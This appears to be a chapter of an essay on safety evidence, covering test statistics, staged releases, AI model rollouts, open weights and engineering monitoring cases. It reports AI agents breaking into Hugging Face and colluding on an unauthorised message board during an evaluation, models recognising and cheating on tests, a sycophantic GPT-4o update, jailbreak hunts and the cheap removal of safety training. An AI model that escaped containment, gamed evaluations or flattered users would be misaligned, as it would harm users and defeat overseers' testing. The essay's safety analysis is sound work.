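The rule of three assumes that every trial is independent. Suppose a developer's 10,000 test conversations consist of 500 prompts run 20 times each. If the model always handles a given prompt equally well, the developer has only 500 independent trials, and the upper limit on failures is 6 million in a billion conversations instead of 300,000. Most models vary somewhat between runs, so the test is equivalent to somewhere between 500 and 10,000 independent trials.

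Trials can also influence one another directly. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. The evaluation group METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board. Counting them as 1,200 independent trials would have overstated the evidence. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extends the conservative method to such cases. The assessor states how confident they are that one failure makes the next more or less likely.

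A test may also leave out conditions that occur in use. If 1% of real conversations are in a language the testers never tried, and the model fails in one in 100 of those, a billion conversations will include 100,000 of these failures. More testing in the other languages would not reveal them. The National Academies describe medical imaging systems that learned from a university hospital's patients and then made more mistakes at hospitals with a different mix of patients. Machine-learning systems often perform worse on cases that were rare in their training data, so their error rate rises wherever those cases are common.

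Engineers cannot always tell which differences between a test and real use matter. To test whether a jet engine can survive hitting birds, they run it at full power and fire dead birds into it from a cannon. They use freshly killed birds because thawed ones have lost moisture. In *The Aviation Paradox* (2017), Downer reports that experts still argue about what kind of bird to use, how many to fire and at what speed.

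A clean record is also direct evidence only about the version that was tested. Zhao and colleagues calculated how much of the 69 million miles would carry over to an updated car. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, all of them do. If the assessor is 99% confident, the new version needs about 19 million clean miles of its own, and at 80% confidence it needs about 170 million. The 170 million is more than the original version needed because the assessor has strong grounds for believing that the first version met its design goal, but is less sure that the new version is no worse than the first.

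Because the simple calculation can go wrong in so many ways, it is best used to reject claims. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a researcher's post on a system-safety mailing list, recommends checking whether a claim would hold if nothing changed and all the evidence were relevant. A claim that fails this check needs no further analysis.

### Tests of AI models

A model may also do poorly on a test for dangerous abilities because the testers failed to bring out what it can do, so OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent's scores as lower bounds. Models did better on the simulated network attack with a larger computing budget, so ten failures with a small budget support a limit on the success rate for that budget only. To make a claim about what attackers could do, testers have to try at least as hard as attackers would.

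High scores can mislead too. Amin Karbasi of Cisco suggested in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that if every model scores 95% on a test, companies may be training their models on it. If so, the test measures how well the models answer familiar questions, and they may do much worse on new ones.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that models increasingly cheat in evaluations and learn when they are being evaluated. Testers then have to work out how such a model would behave outside the test. In the Hugging Face case, METR thought the agents' main motive was to learn how the evaluation scored them.

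The more a model's behaviour improves when it recognises a test, the weaker the evidence from that test. Suppose a model recognises 90% of 10,000 test conversations and always behaves well in those. Only the other 1,000 show how it behaves when it believes the conversation is real. The limit rises to 3 in 1,000, which allows 3 million failures in a billion conversations. If the model recognises every test, a clean record is no evidence of how it behaves in normal use, however many conversations the developer runs.

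Developers can search a model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. The share of tests that prompt such remarks is therefore best treated as a minimum for the share the model recognises. A better check is to compare how the model behaves in tests and in real conversations, if somebody can identify the failures in both.

### How people know that airliners are reliable

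Airliners seem to contradict all this. Regulators approve a new type before it carries passengers, partly because of calculations that each critical system will fail less than once in a billion hours. According to Downer, the service records of most types have later matched those calculations.

*From rigid orderliness to barely controlled chaos* (Hayes and Skogstad, 2025) gives the conventional explanation as strict certification combined with redundancy. Engineers test each part separately and multiply the failure probabilities, which is valid only if the parts fail independently.

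*When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) collects cases in which backups were not independent. In 1982 volcanic ash stopped all four engines of a Boeing 747 over the Indian Ocean, although the crew restarted them. In 1989 shrapnel from an exploding engine cut all three hydraulic systems of a DC-10. Before these incidents, the aviation industry had treated such complete failures as practically impossible. In 1996 the Ariane 5 rocket broke up on its first flight after its main and backup guidance computers, which ran identical software, shut down within a fraction of a second of each other.

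Downer thinks regulators can predict an airliner's reliability because they already know how similar aircraft have performed. A new airliner differs little from its predecessors. Manufacturers adopted electronic flight controls and composite materials only after decades of military use. Investigators also study accidents and near misses in detail, and designers correct the problems the investigators find. Because the basic design stays the same, those corrections remain useful in the next aircraft.

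Long service provides a larger sample than any test programme could. Boeing 737s made about 232 million flights while Concorde was in service. If a certain kind of failure had never occurred on those flights, the rule of three would put its rate below about one in 77 million.

Concorde differed from the standard airliner design in its wings, materials, speed and altitude. It made about 50,000 flights and had one fatal crash, in 2000. Downer concludes that it was at least ten times less reliable than conventional airliners. One crash is weak evidence for this, though a plane with a true rate of one crash in a million flights would have had only about a 5% chance of crashing in 50,000. Even if Concorde had never crashed, its record would have been consistent with a crash rate as high as one in about 17,000 flights.

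Like aircraft, nuclear reactors have redundancy and strict regulators, but there are only about 400 of them and their designs vary widely. They have had more serious accidents than official assessments predicted. This fits Downer's view, although reactors differ from aircraft in many other ways.

The two explanations are hard to separate because airliners have had certification, redundancy and stable designs all at once. Certification also helps keep designs stable by making changes slow and expensive, and redundancy clearly helps when one engine fails for an ordinary reason. Downer's argument is therefore more convincing about how people know that airliners are reliable, which tests and calculations alone could not have shown, than about what made them reliable.

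The method depends on judging correctly how much has changed. In *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, Downer notes that regulators can demand more scrutiny for new designs than for light modifications but can never define a light modification perfectly. Hayes and Skogstad cite the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes as an example of what can happen when people underestimate a change.

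Replacing a system often makes that judgement much harder. Hayes and Skogstad interviewed ten experts about AI in aviation, where regulators currently allow it only in systems that are not critical to safety. One said that makers of aircraft components spend five years researching, testing and qualifying a part and then avoid changing it. That expert worried that AI developers would release new versions so quickly that "we don't even have the time to look back" at how each one performed.

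An AI model used by millions of people could complete 3 billion conversations far sooner than a fleet of airliners could fly 3 billion hours. The record from a few months of service may therefore be enough to support a strong claim about failures that users or automatic checks reliably notice, but not about harm that takes longer to appear or that nobody traces back to the model.

When a developer replaces the model, the old model's record counts only to the extent that there is good reason to think the new model is no worse. Retraining can change behaviour in ways nobody intended, so 99% confidence that it is no worse would be hard to justify. The developer can preserve more of the evidence by keeping some safety components separate and unchanged, such as a filter that blocks certain requests or a control that limits what the model can do. The developer still needs to check that these components'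 record holds for each new model, which may produce outputs they have never had to handle.

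## Releasing in stages

When testing cannot show that a system is safe enough for everyone to use, its builders can release it in stages. They start with a small group or mild conditions and widen the release only after checking the results. A dangerous fault then harms fewer people before someone notices it.

Before they start, the builders need to decide who gets the change first, how long each stage lasts, what they will measure, what result allows the next stage, and how they will reverse it. The table shows an invented plan for a change to a web service that handles a million sessions a day.

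| Who gets the change | Minimum time | What the team measures, and the result it needs | How the team reverses the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 employees | 2 days | Reported problems: no lost data, no security fault, an explanation for every report | Switch staff accounts back |
| 1% of users, chosen at random | 7 days | Errors: no serious fault, and good evidence that the error rate has risen by less than 0.2 percentage points | Return the group to the old version within 10 minutes |
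| 10% of users | 7 days | The same, plus server load and complaints within limits set beforehand | The same |
| Everyone | 30 days of close observation | The same, plus effects that take weeks to appear | Keep the old version ready to run |

The team should write down in advance the results required to move to the next stage, because people who have promised a launch date can explain away almost any ambiguous figure afterwards. It should choose the early users at random, because employees and volunteers tend to know a product well and may avoid whatever breaks it. The team should also rehearse switching back to the old version, which will not restore the service if the new version has converted stored data into a format that the old one cannot read.

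### The TGN1412 trial

TGN1412, an antibody developed by the German company TeGenero, activated T cells, the white blood cells that direct much of the immune response, without the signal they normally need from their main receptor. In animals it had mostly multiplied the T cells that restrain the immune system and caused no detectable harm. The first human trial took place in London on 13 March 2006.

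The starting dose looked cautious. The AstraZeneca scientist Jennifer Sims retraces the developers' calculation in *Calculation of the Minimum Anticipated Biological Effect Level (MABEL)*. Monkeys had tolerated 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, equivalent to 16 in humans after adjusting for body size. US guidance called for a safety factor of at least 10, which would have allowed a starting dose of up to 1.6. The developers used a factor of 160 and started at 0.1, one five-hundredth of the dose the monkeys had tolerated.

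Sims then works out what that dose would do in a human body. In a 70-kilogram man, 0.1 milligrams per kilogram comes to 7 milligrams in about 2.5 litres of blood plasma, a concentration of 18.7 nanomoles per litre. The share of the drug's target receptors that it occupies is roughly:

share occupied = concentration ÷ (concentration + 1.88)

The first dose of TGN1412 given to people was enough to occupy about 90% of the drug's receptors, as calculated from the concentration at which it occupies half of them. That can be a reasonable first dose for a drug that blocks a receptor, but TGN1412 switched its receptor on. To occupy less than 10%, the developers would have had to start at about 0.001 milligrams per kilogram, a hundredth of the dose they chose. They had chosen their dose by dividing a monkey dose by a large number, without establishing that monkeys and people were similarly sensitive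 to the drug.

Eight healthy men took part, six on the drug and two on a placebo. Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues, who treated the six in intensive care, report in *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody* (2006) that the infusions began at 8 a.m. and were given ten minutes apart. Five of the six developed a severe headache between 50 and 90 minutes after their infusion, and all six had back pain within 95 minutes. Even if the first man had fallen ill after only 50 minutes, staff would already have been starting the sixth infusion.

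The men's immune systems were releasing large amounts of inflammatory proteins, and the level of one rose more than six-hundredfold in the first hour. Under the trial's protocol, an outside laboratory analysed blood samples taken eight hours after the infusions, so the doctors had no results as the men deteriorated. The men's blood pressure fell after about four hours. After 12 hours one man needed a ventilator, and four hours later the doctors moved the other five to intensive care as well. All six survived, but they all had lung damage and failing kidneys. Two needed intensive organ support, for 8 and 16 days, and one of these two lost patches of tissue on his fingers and toes.

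Regulators found no contamination and no mistake in making or giving the drug. A British expert group led by Gordon Duff made 22 recommendations, including that the volunteers should have received the drug one at a time, with an observation period after each, according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *Northwick trial tragedy* (2007).

When scientists later added TGN1412 to blood samples, the samples did not reproduce the volunteers' reaction, so another such test would not have prevented the disaster. Dosing the volunteers two hours apart would probably have spared five of the six, even though nobody yet understood what the drug did. A one-day gap would have shown the full severity of the reaction.

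### Rules on starting doses and staggered dosing

European regulators issued guidance on a drug's first human trials in 2007 and revised it in 2017. Pink Sheet's *EMA First-In-Human Trial Proposals Focus On Dosing, Non-Clinical Data, Study Design* reported that the revision drew partly on a disaster in a French trial in early 2016. Under the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* (2017), the first dose for healthy volunteers should be too low to have the drug's intended effect, unless the company has a strong scientific reason for a higher one. To find that level, the company has to consider results from human cells as well as from animals.

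One volunteer receives the drug first, either alone or at the same time as one person on a placebo. Staff observe them for a period that depends on how the drug behaves and how uncertain its effects are. They review all the data before dosing the rest of the group, and review the group's data before raising the dose.

Dosing stops if one healthy volunteer has a serious reaction that the drug may have caused, or if two in the same group have severe reactions that fall short of "serious". Researchers may not repeat a dose that triggered a rule against going higher. A review group must put its conclusions in writing before the trial moves on. The trial plan may allow extra time for a review, but shortening one before a dose increase requires a formal amendment. Other industries could easily copy this last rule, which addresses the most common pressure on a schedule.

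A low first dose postpones the danger, since researchers eventually have to give doses large enough to have an effect. If the researchers testing TGN1412 had started at 0.001 milligrams per kilogram and tripled the dose each time, the fifth increase would have taken them past 0.1. Sims warns that the right size for each increase depends on how steeply the effect rises with the dose. Some drugs do almost nothing up to a certain dose and then act at nearly full strength, so even a modest increase can be dangerous. One of her suggestions is to split a dose over three days, with 10% on the first, 30% on the second and 60% on the third.

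Dosing one person first works best against reactions that nearly everyone has, such as the reaction to TGN1412. If a drug harms one person in ten, dosing one volunteer has only a 10% chance of revealing the harm, and dosing six has a 47% chance.

### Wider limits in flight testing

Test pilots also have to choose how big a step to take. They begin with moderate speeds and gentle manoeuvres, well inside the engineers' calculated limits, and approach those limits in small steps. One danger is flutter, a vibration that can break up an aircraft within seconds because the airflow feeds energy into a wing or tail faster than the structure can absorb it.

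At each new speed, the crew shakes the aircraft, for example with a sharp movement of the controls. Engineers measure the damping, which is how quickly the vibration dies away. Suppose it is 8% at 300 knots, 6% at 320 and 4% at 340. If it kept falling at that rate, it would reach zero at 380 knots, where flutter would begin. If the aircraft is meant to fly at 400, the engineers have to stop and change the design. Damping sometimes falls much faster than this, so they increase the speed in smaller steps near the calculated limit.

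They widen the range of loads in the same way. Pilots make progressively tighter turns and pull-ups while sensors record the strain in the structure. If the stress at half the maximum load is 10% higher than predicted, the wing is in no danger yet. But the same percentage error at full load would use up a fifth of the reserve that a safety factor of 1.5 provides, so the engineers need to explain the discrepancy before they test higher loads.

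Flight testers have two advantages over the doctors who ran the TGN1412 trial in London. Damping usually declines before flutter begins, so a harmless measurement can warn of the danger, and the pilot can then slow down. Each TGN1412 infusion took no more than six minutes, and the first symptoms came most of an hour later, too late to stop the infusion. The European guideline suggests that a slow infusion may be safer than a rapid injection because staff can stop it early.

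### How many sessions a stage needs

Software teams can expose thousands of users to a change within hours, so they can calculate how large a stage has to be. They call the small first group of users or machines a canary. If a fault affects one session in 10,000, the chance that it appears at least once in 10,000 sessions is:

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^10,000 = 0.63

The team therefore has a 37% chance of seeing no occurrences. By the rule of three, it needs about 30,000 sessions for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. On the service in the table, a canary of 1% of users produces 10,000 sessions a day, so this takes three days.

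Someone also has to notice the fault. A crash is logged automatically, but a wrong answer may go unrecorded. If only one affected user in ten complains, the team needs 300,000 sessions for a 95% chance of receiving at least one complaint. The same canary would take a month to reach that number.

Often the old version produces errors too, and the team wants to know whether the new one produces more. It then compares the canary with an equally large group on the old version. If the old error rate is p₁ and the new one is p₂, the number of sessions needed in each group is about:

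7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The 7.85 follows from two common choices. The team accepts a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none, and it wants an 80% chance (80% power) of detecting a real difference of the stated size. The table assumes an old error rate of 1%.

| New error rate | Sessions needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 2.0% | 2,300 |
| 1.5% | 7,700 |
| 1.2% | 43,000 |
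| 1.1% | 163,000 |

If the error rate rose from 1% to 1.2%, the team would expect about 430 errors in 43,000 sessions on the old version and 516 in the same number on the new one. Random variation often produces a gap of 30, so a smaller sample could easily hide the change. On the same service, a canary receiving 1% of traffic takes a little over four days to collect 43,000 sessions. A full week is better because people may use the service differently at weekends.

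A team can misread such a comparison by treating "no significant difference" as enough reason to continue. If each group has 2,000 sessions and 20 errors, the observed rates are identical, but the data are still consistent with a rise from 1% to about 1.6%. With 43,000 sessions and 430 errors in each group, the highest plausible rise is about 0.13 percentage points. The invented plan therefore requires evidence that the rise is below 0.2 points, so a sample that is too small delays the release.

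Teams that watch many measures will often see false alarms. If they check 20 unrelated measures, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 64%. After a few false alarms, people start to ignore them. It is better to choose a handful of measures that can block the release and use the others to decide what to investigate.

Small stages also limit the harm done while people work out what has gone wrong. Suppose a change breaks 1% of sessions and the team needs six hours to notice and reverse it. About 2,500 sessions fail if everyone has the change, compared with about 25 if only a 1% canary has it.

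### Harms that stages miss

A stage of 30,000 sessions will usually reveal a fault that occurs in one session in 10,000, but it has only a 3% chance of revealing one that occurs in one session in a million. After full release, with about a million sessions a day, the rarer fault appears about once a day. The only remedies are longer stages and continued monitoring after the last stage.

Harm can also appear after a stage has ended. The European drug guideline gives the example of a trial that decides on the next dose after 48 hours, even though a serious event may occur on day seven. It advises reviewers to recheck every earlier group before each dose increase. Similarly, a software team can keep a small random group of users on the old version for several months and compare them with the other users to detect slow changes.

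Some effects arise only when nearly everyone has the system. A navigation app that sends 1% of drivers down a quiet street saves them time. A canary release would show this benefit, but not the traffic jam the app would cause by sending every driver there. Criminals may also have little interest in a product until enough people use it to make an attack profitable, so builders learn little about misuse from an uneventful first stage.

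Stages cannot help with changes that bypass them, such as the faulty CrowdStrike update that crashed millions of Windows computers in July 2024.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released a bad update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, despite running a small-scale trial first. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

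OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened. The company had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including one that rewarded the model during training for answers users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The update did well on most of OpenAI's automated pre-launch tests, none of which specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI then gave it to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares two versions on different groups, and those users seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt "slightly off", but OpenAI gave more weight to the good results and released the update.

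Adding more users to the A/B test would probably not have helped. The test relied on signs of approval, such as thumbs-up ratings and preferences between answers, and flattery wins approval. OpenAI had also trained the update partly on the same kind of rating. The experts' doubts were the only evidence that did not depend on whether users were pleased, and the release process did not require anyone to resolve them.

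The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday, so when OpenAI monitored the model over the weekend, there was no smaller group left to observe. By Sunday it had decided that the behaviour was unacceptable, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the damage. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours and could not undo the advice people had already received.

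OpenAI said it would treat problems such as deception and unreliable or unhealthy behaviour as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was a tester's judgement and the A/B figures looked good. It promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. For some releases, it also planned an extra stage in which volunteers would try the model and comment on it directly. This stage addresses the failure better than a larger A/B test would, because volunteers can describe a problem that no existing measure captures.

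### Restricted releases of AI models in 2026

The first stage of an AI model's release begins when employees start to use it. If the model can run programs, it can damage the company's systems, and with internet access it can affect other people. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation. Employees are a small group, but their accounts may give a model access to source code and research computers that customers cannot reach. Developers therefore need a plan for this stage too, with narrow permissions at first, records of what the model does and stated conditions for stopping.

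In early April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations instead of the public, because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The organisations were to use the model to repair important software before attackers had anything similar. The programme's page, *Project Glasswing*, lists Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the first partners.

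Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, reports that the partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about a month. Cloudflare alone found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. Reviewers, most of them from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of the flaws the model had rated serious. They confirmed that 91% were real and 62% were serious.

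The partners and Anthropic also learned that people could not repair the flaws as fast as the model found them. Of 530 serious open-source flaws Anthropic reported, maintainers had patched 75, although most were still within the usual 90-day period for a fix. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. The backlog affected the whole software industry, and it appeared early because the first users were large organisations searching widely used code.

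Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing on 2 June, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) made general release depend on "highly robust safeguards" that neither the company nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. One week later, Anthropic said its safeguards were robust enough and released Claude Fable 5 to the public. When a release condition has no numerical threshold, the company decides whether it has been met, and outsiders have nothing to check that decision against.

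Anthropic published evidence for its decision. Separate AI systems watch for requests about cyberattacks and for most requests about biology or chemistry, and pass them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Outsiders in a paid competition spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past the safeguards on almost any request, and found none. By the rule of three, that result is still consistent with one success per 330 hours or so of similar effort. The UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief test. Anthropic said it was probably impossible to prevent all such jailbreaks, and that it aimed to make them slow and costly enough to catch before anyone used them widely.

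These attacks on the safeguards provided most of the evidence that justified the wider release. The Glasswing partners' work showed how powerful the model was, but they were trusted organisations using it for defence, so their use could not show what criminals would be able to do with it.

Anthropic also staged the release by ability. The public got Fable 5, while approved partners got Mythos 5, which had some of the safeguards removed. Anthropic did the same with the 5.1 versions in September, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). This arrangement can continue indefinitely, whereas a canary release ends when everyone has the new version.

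OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had a much shorter restricted stage. At the US government's request, OpenAI opened the model on 26 June to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) explains that the preview would test whether the safeguards limited misuse and whether legitimate users could still do their work. Users could expect some requests to be wrongly blocked and some answers to be delayed while a second model reviewed them. The announcement set no threshold for either problem that would determine whether the next stage went ahead.

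OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, after a 13-day preview and with government approval, according to Techopedia's *U.S. Government Had to Sign Off Before OpenAI Shipped GPT-5.6*. At the general release, IT Brief UK reported that OpenAI had used about 700,000 hours of processor time on automated attacks against its safeguards. OpenAI had already reported more than 700,000 hours on the first day of the preview, so most of that testing took place before the partners had access. The preview was long enough to find safeguards that often obstructed ordinary work, but too short to reveal much about slow or rare harm.

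Restricted stages also have a drawback. OpenAI objected that the government's process kept its best tools from people who defend computer systems. This objection is strongest when rivals are close behind, because defenders then have little time before attackers get a similar model. Anthropic expected many other companies to have a similar model within 6 to 12 months. The short time is more a reason to admit many defenders early, as Anthropic did in June, than to skip the restricted stage.

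### Open weights cannot be recalled

In June 2026, Anthropic suspended Fable 5 for all its customers after a US government order, and later restored it. Anthropic could do this because customers reach the model through computers that it and its business partners control. A developer gives up this control when it publishes a model's weights, the adjustable values that training produces, because anyone can then download them and run the model privately.

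Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, write that once someone downloads a copy of a model, the developer can no longer monitor or limit that copy's use, cut off an abuser, repair a safeguard or retire the model. If the developer publishes a corrected version, people who prefer the old one can keep it.

Developers also learn little about altered copies from testing the original model. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 of computing. Good evidence that the original refuses dangerous requests may therefore not apply to the versions people use a month later.

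Open weights let researchers examine a model independently, people adapt it to neglected languages, and users keep private data on their own machines. In 2024 a US government review found too little evidence to justify restricting them. Toh and Jain would keep weaker models open and restrict only the most capable ones. Their proposal is sensible because the decision should depend on the worst harm an altered copy could do, and a weak model can do only limited harm even when altered.

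A developer that intends to publish a model's weights can still release the model in stages first. It can offer the model through its own servers for several months, while it is still able to correct or withdraw the model. It can then have specialists try to remove the safeguards and measure what the altered model can do, since an attacker would use that version. They should work on the developer's own computers, because a single leaked copy would be as hard to recall as a public release.

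## Monitoring the system and stopping it

Builders can still monitor a system after releasing it to everyone, but monitoring helps only if somebody acts on the results. A monitoring plan is therefore mostly a set of decisions made in advance, as for each stage of a release: what to measure, which values are unacceptable, what to do when one appears, and who must do it.

### Peck's observational method

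Before digging a deep excavation, engineers sample the soil from only a few boreholes, and the clay in between may be weaker. Designing for the worst possible soil is expensive, but designing for average soil is dangerous if nobody checks. Ralph Peck's lecture *Advantages and Limitations of the Observational Method in Applied Soil Mechanics* (1969) describes a way to combine the two approaches.

The engineers first explore the site well enough to know its general pattern. They work out the most probable conditions and the worst they can conceive, and design for the most probable. They then choose what to measure during the work and calculate the readings they should get under each set of conditions. Before digging starts, they prepare an action for every significant deviation they can foresee. As the work proceeds, they take the readings and change the design to suit. Peck considered the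 prepared actions essential. O'Brien, Liew and colleagues (2026) recall in *The Observational Method* that he thought engineers without them were giving the method only "lip service".

Suppose that engineers expect a retaining wall to move inwards by 40 millimetres at one stage of digging. In the weakest clay that fits their samples, it would move 110. A gas main behind the wall can tolerate 90. The trigger level, at which the crew must act, has to be low enough to leave time for the action:

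highest safe trigger = limit − (fastest plausible movement per day × days needed to respond) − measurement error

If the wall could move 4 millimetres a day and the crew needs four days to fit extra struts, daily readings give a response time of up to five days, during which the wall could move 20 millimetres. With a measurement error of 2 millimetres, the trigger can be no higher than 90 − 20 − 2 = 68 millimetres. With weekly readings, the response could take 11 days, and the trigger falls to 44 millimetres. This is so close to the expected movement of 40 millimetres that ordinary variation would often reach it.

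| Wall movement at this stage | Action the engineers have prepared |
|---|---|
| Up to 50 mm | Continue digging and read the instruments daily |
| 50 to 68 mm | Read them twice a day, inspect the struts and bring spare ones to the site |
| Above 68 mm | Stop digging and fit the spare struts; a senior engineer outside the site team must approve a restart |
| No reading for a day | Stop digging until the instruments work again |

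O'Brien and his co-authors describe the usual version of this table as a traffic light. They also give cases where engineers could not use the method safely. At Limehouse Basin in London, a trial suggested that a temporary wall might fail within seven days, too soon for the crew to intervene. In one set of tunnels at Heathrow, the lining could have collapsed suddenly, and engineers could not reliably measure the stress that would have warned them.

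They advise starting from more cautious assumptions than Peck's most probable conditions, then relaxing the design as readings justify it. Specialists often cannot agree on what is most probable, especially for an old building whose structure nobody knows well. The advice is even more relevant to a new kind of system, because its builders have little experience to judge this by.

Peck's method prepares people only for deviations they can foresee. But a reading far from its predicted value can lead them to a cause they have not thought of, if they look for the cause and don't simply change the prediction.

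### The Nicoll Highway collapse

On 20 April 2004, about 80 metres of an excavation for a metro line in Singapore collapsed, killing four workers. Part of the Nicoll Highway, a six-lane road alongside, sank by up to 13 metres. *Case Histories of Failure of Deep Excavation* (Endicott, 2013) describes how two concrete walls about 20 metres apart held back soft marine clay, braced by steel struts between them. When the excavation collapsed, the crew had dug down about 30 metres and fitted nine of the ten planned levels of struts.

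The design contained two serious errors. The designers had used a computer program in a way that overestimated the clay's strength, so it predicted only about half the wall movement that a suitable method would have. The connections between the struts and the walers, the horizontal beams along the walls, were also much too weak. According to the Singapore government's *Committee of Inquiry Concludes String of Critical Design Errors Caused Collapse* (2005), errors in design and construction left this support system about 50% weaker than it should have been.

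Instruments in the section that collapsed gave several warnings. When the wall's movement exceeded the alarm level, the project raised the level, and later raised it again. Each time, engineers justified the change with a back analysis, which means adjusting a computer model until it reproduces the readings. They weakened the soil in the model until the wall's greatest movement matched. But weaker soil should also have pushed harder on the struts, and the measured forces in the struts were falling. The model also didn't match the curve of the wall, which had bent more than the concrete could safely take. Endicott thinks a correct analysis would have revealed a problem with the struts.

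The committee of inquiry concluded that back analysis is dangerous when it becomes "a curve fitting exercise" to justify further work. All the experts who testified agreed that work in that area should have stopped because of what the second analysis showed.

The alarms on the struts had a simpler fault. Engineers had set them to warn only of too much force, starting at 50% of the design load. The crew was supposed to jack each strut to 75% of its maximum design force before locking it in place. At the ninth level, the force fell to a fifth of that within an hour and never exceeded 35% of the design load, so no alarm went off. Just before the collapse, the nine levels together provided 67% of the designed support.

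At about 8 a.m. on the last day, staff noticed that walers at the ninth level were buckling. The site engineer checked the computer monitoring and was reassured because the forces were below the alarm levels, but the low forces meant that the struts were not holding the walls properly. Workers tried to strengthen the walers with concrete while the steel made loud noises for six hours. The order to evacuate came in mid-afternoon, too late for the four people who died when the excavation collapsed at about 3.30.

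Nobody had issued a stop-work order, which the committee called a critical safety failure. Ng (2021) writes in *Revisiting Lessons Learned from the Nicoll Highway Collapse* that the walls had moved more than 400 millimetres without alarming anyone on the project. The builder, under pressure over cost and time, hoped the ground would stabilise if the crew finished quickly. According to Endicott, the crew was trying to do two months' work in one to meet a handover date.

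The hope of finishing quickly had some basis, because an open excavation in soft clay can keep moving after the digging stops. The inquiry listed leaving large spans without struts for a long time as one of the contributory causes. Ng recommends stopping to strengthen the weak areas, which requires a design prepared in advance and spare steel as well as an order to stop.

The builders had several warnings before the collapse, although warnings look clearer in hindsight. Walers nearby had buckled in February, and about three months before the collapse a university professor had told the project team that it was using the computer program wrongly. The readings had also exceeded the review levels repeatedly. If an engineer outside the project had needed to approve any change to an alarm level, somebody would at least have had to explain why the struts were carrying less force as the walls moved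 closer together.

Singapore's transport authority later required site staff to immediately report any reading above a trigger level to a committee that included senior staff. It also began hiring the instrument contractors itself, so they no longer worked for the builder. Each stage of digging now has its own trigger levels, which make an early deviation easier to spot than it would be with a single limit for the whole job.

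### Choosing an indicator that tests an assumption

The strut alarms tested the assumption that no strut would carry too much load, but nobody had set an alarm for the equally important assumption that every strut would carry enough. To avoid such gaps, engineers can check that every claim in their safety case and every entry in their assumption register has its own warning sign.

UL 4600, the standard for autonomous products, uses the term safety performance indicator for a measurement with a threshold that tests a claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is wrong or at least in doubt, even if nobody has been hurt.

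For example, suppose the developers of a self-driving car claim that it passes a cyclist with less than 1.5 metres of space no more than once in 10,000 times. In 20,000 passes, they should expect at most two such cases. If the claim were true, the chance of seeing nine or more would be about one in 4,000. So if they see nine, they know that their safety case is wrong, even if there has not been a single crash. Counting deaths would not give them this warning, because deaths are far too rare.

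An indicator should not depend entirely on the part it is meant to test. If a car's vision system records how far away it first detects each pedestrian, the log will omit any pedestrians it missed. The developers need a second source, such as recordings that people or a separate system check later.

| Assumption | Weak indicator | Better indicator |
|---|---|---|
| The struts hold the walls apart | Highest force in any strut | Highest and lowest forces, compared with those predicted for the measured wall movement |
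| The car sees pedestrians at least 50 metres away | Crashes per million miles | Share of pedestrians it first detects at less than 50 metres, checked against separate recordings |
| The team can restore the old version in 10 minutes | Whether a written procedure exists | Time taken in the latest unannounced rehearsal |
| An AI model under test does not alter outside websites | Complaints from website owners | Number of forms it submits to outside sites, with an expected count of zero |

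The better indicators usually cost more to collect. They are also more likely to show problems early, so a manager who is judged on the indicators may prefer the weak ones.

### Why most alarms can be false

When harmful events are very rare, even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a service handles 100 million events a day, of which 100 are harmful. A monitor that catches 99% of the harmful events raises 99 true alarms and misses one.

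If the monitor also wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless events, it raises about 100,000 false alarms, and only about one alarm in 1,000 is real. If each alarm takes two minutes to review, the team needs more than 400 people working eight-hour days. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall a thousandfold, to about one in a million.

The team can raise the monitor's threshold, but the monitor will then miss more harmful events. The team can also send each alarm to a second, more careful check. The table assumes that the monitor catches 80% of harmful events at the stricter threshold and wrongly flags 0.01% of harmless ones, and that the second check passes on 95% of the true alarms and 1% of the false ones.

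| Arrangement | True alarms a day | False alarms a day | Harmful events missed | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original monitor | 99 | 100,000 | 1 | 417 |
| Stricter threshold | 80 | 10,000 | 20 | 42 |
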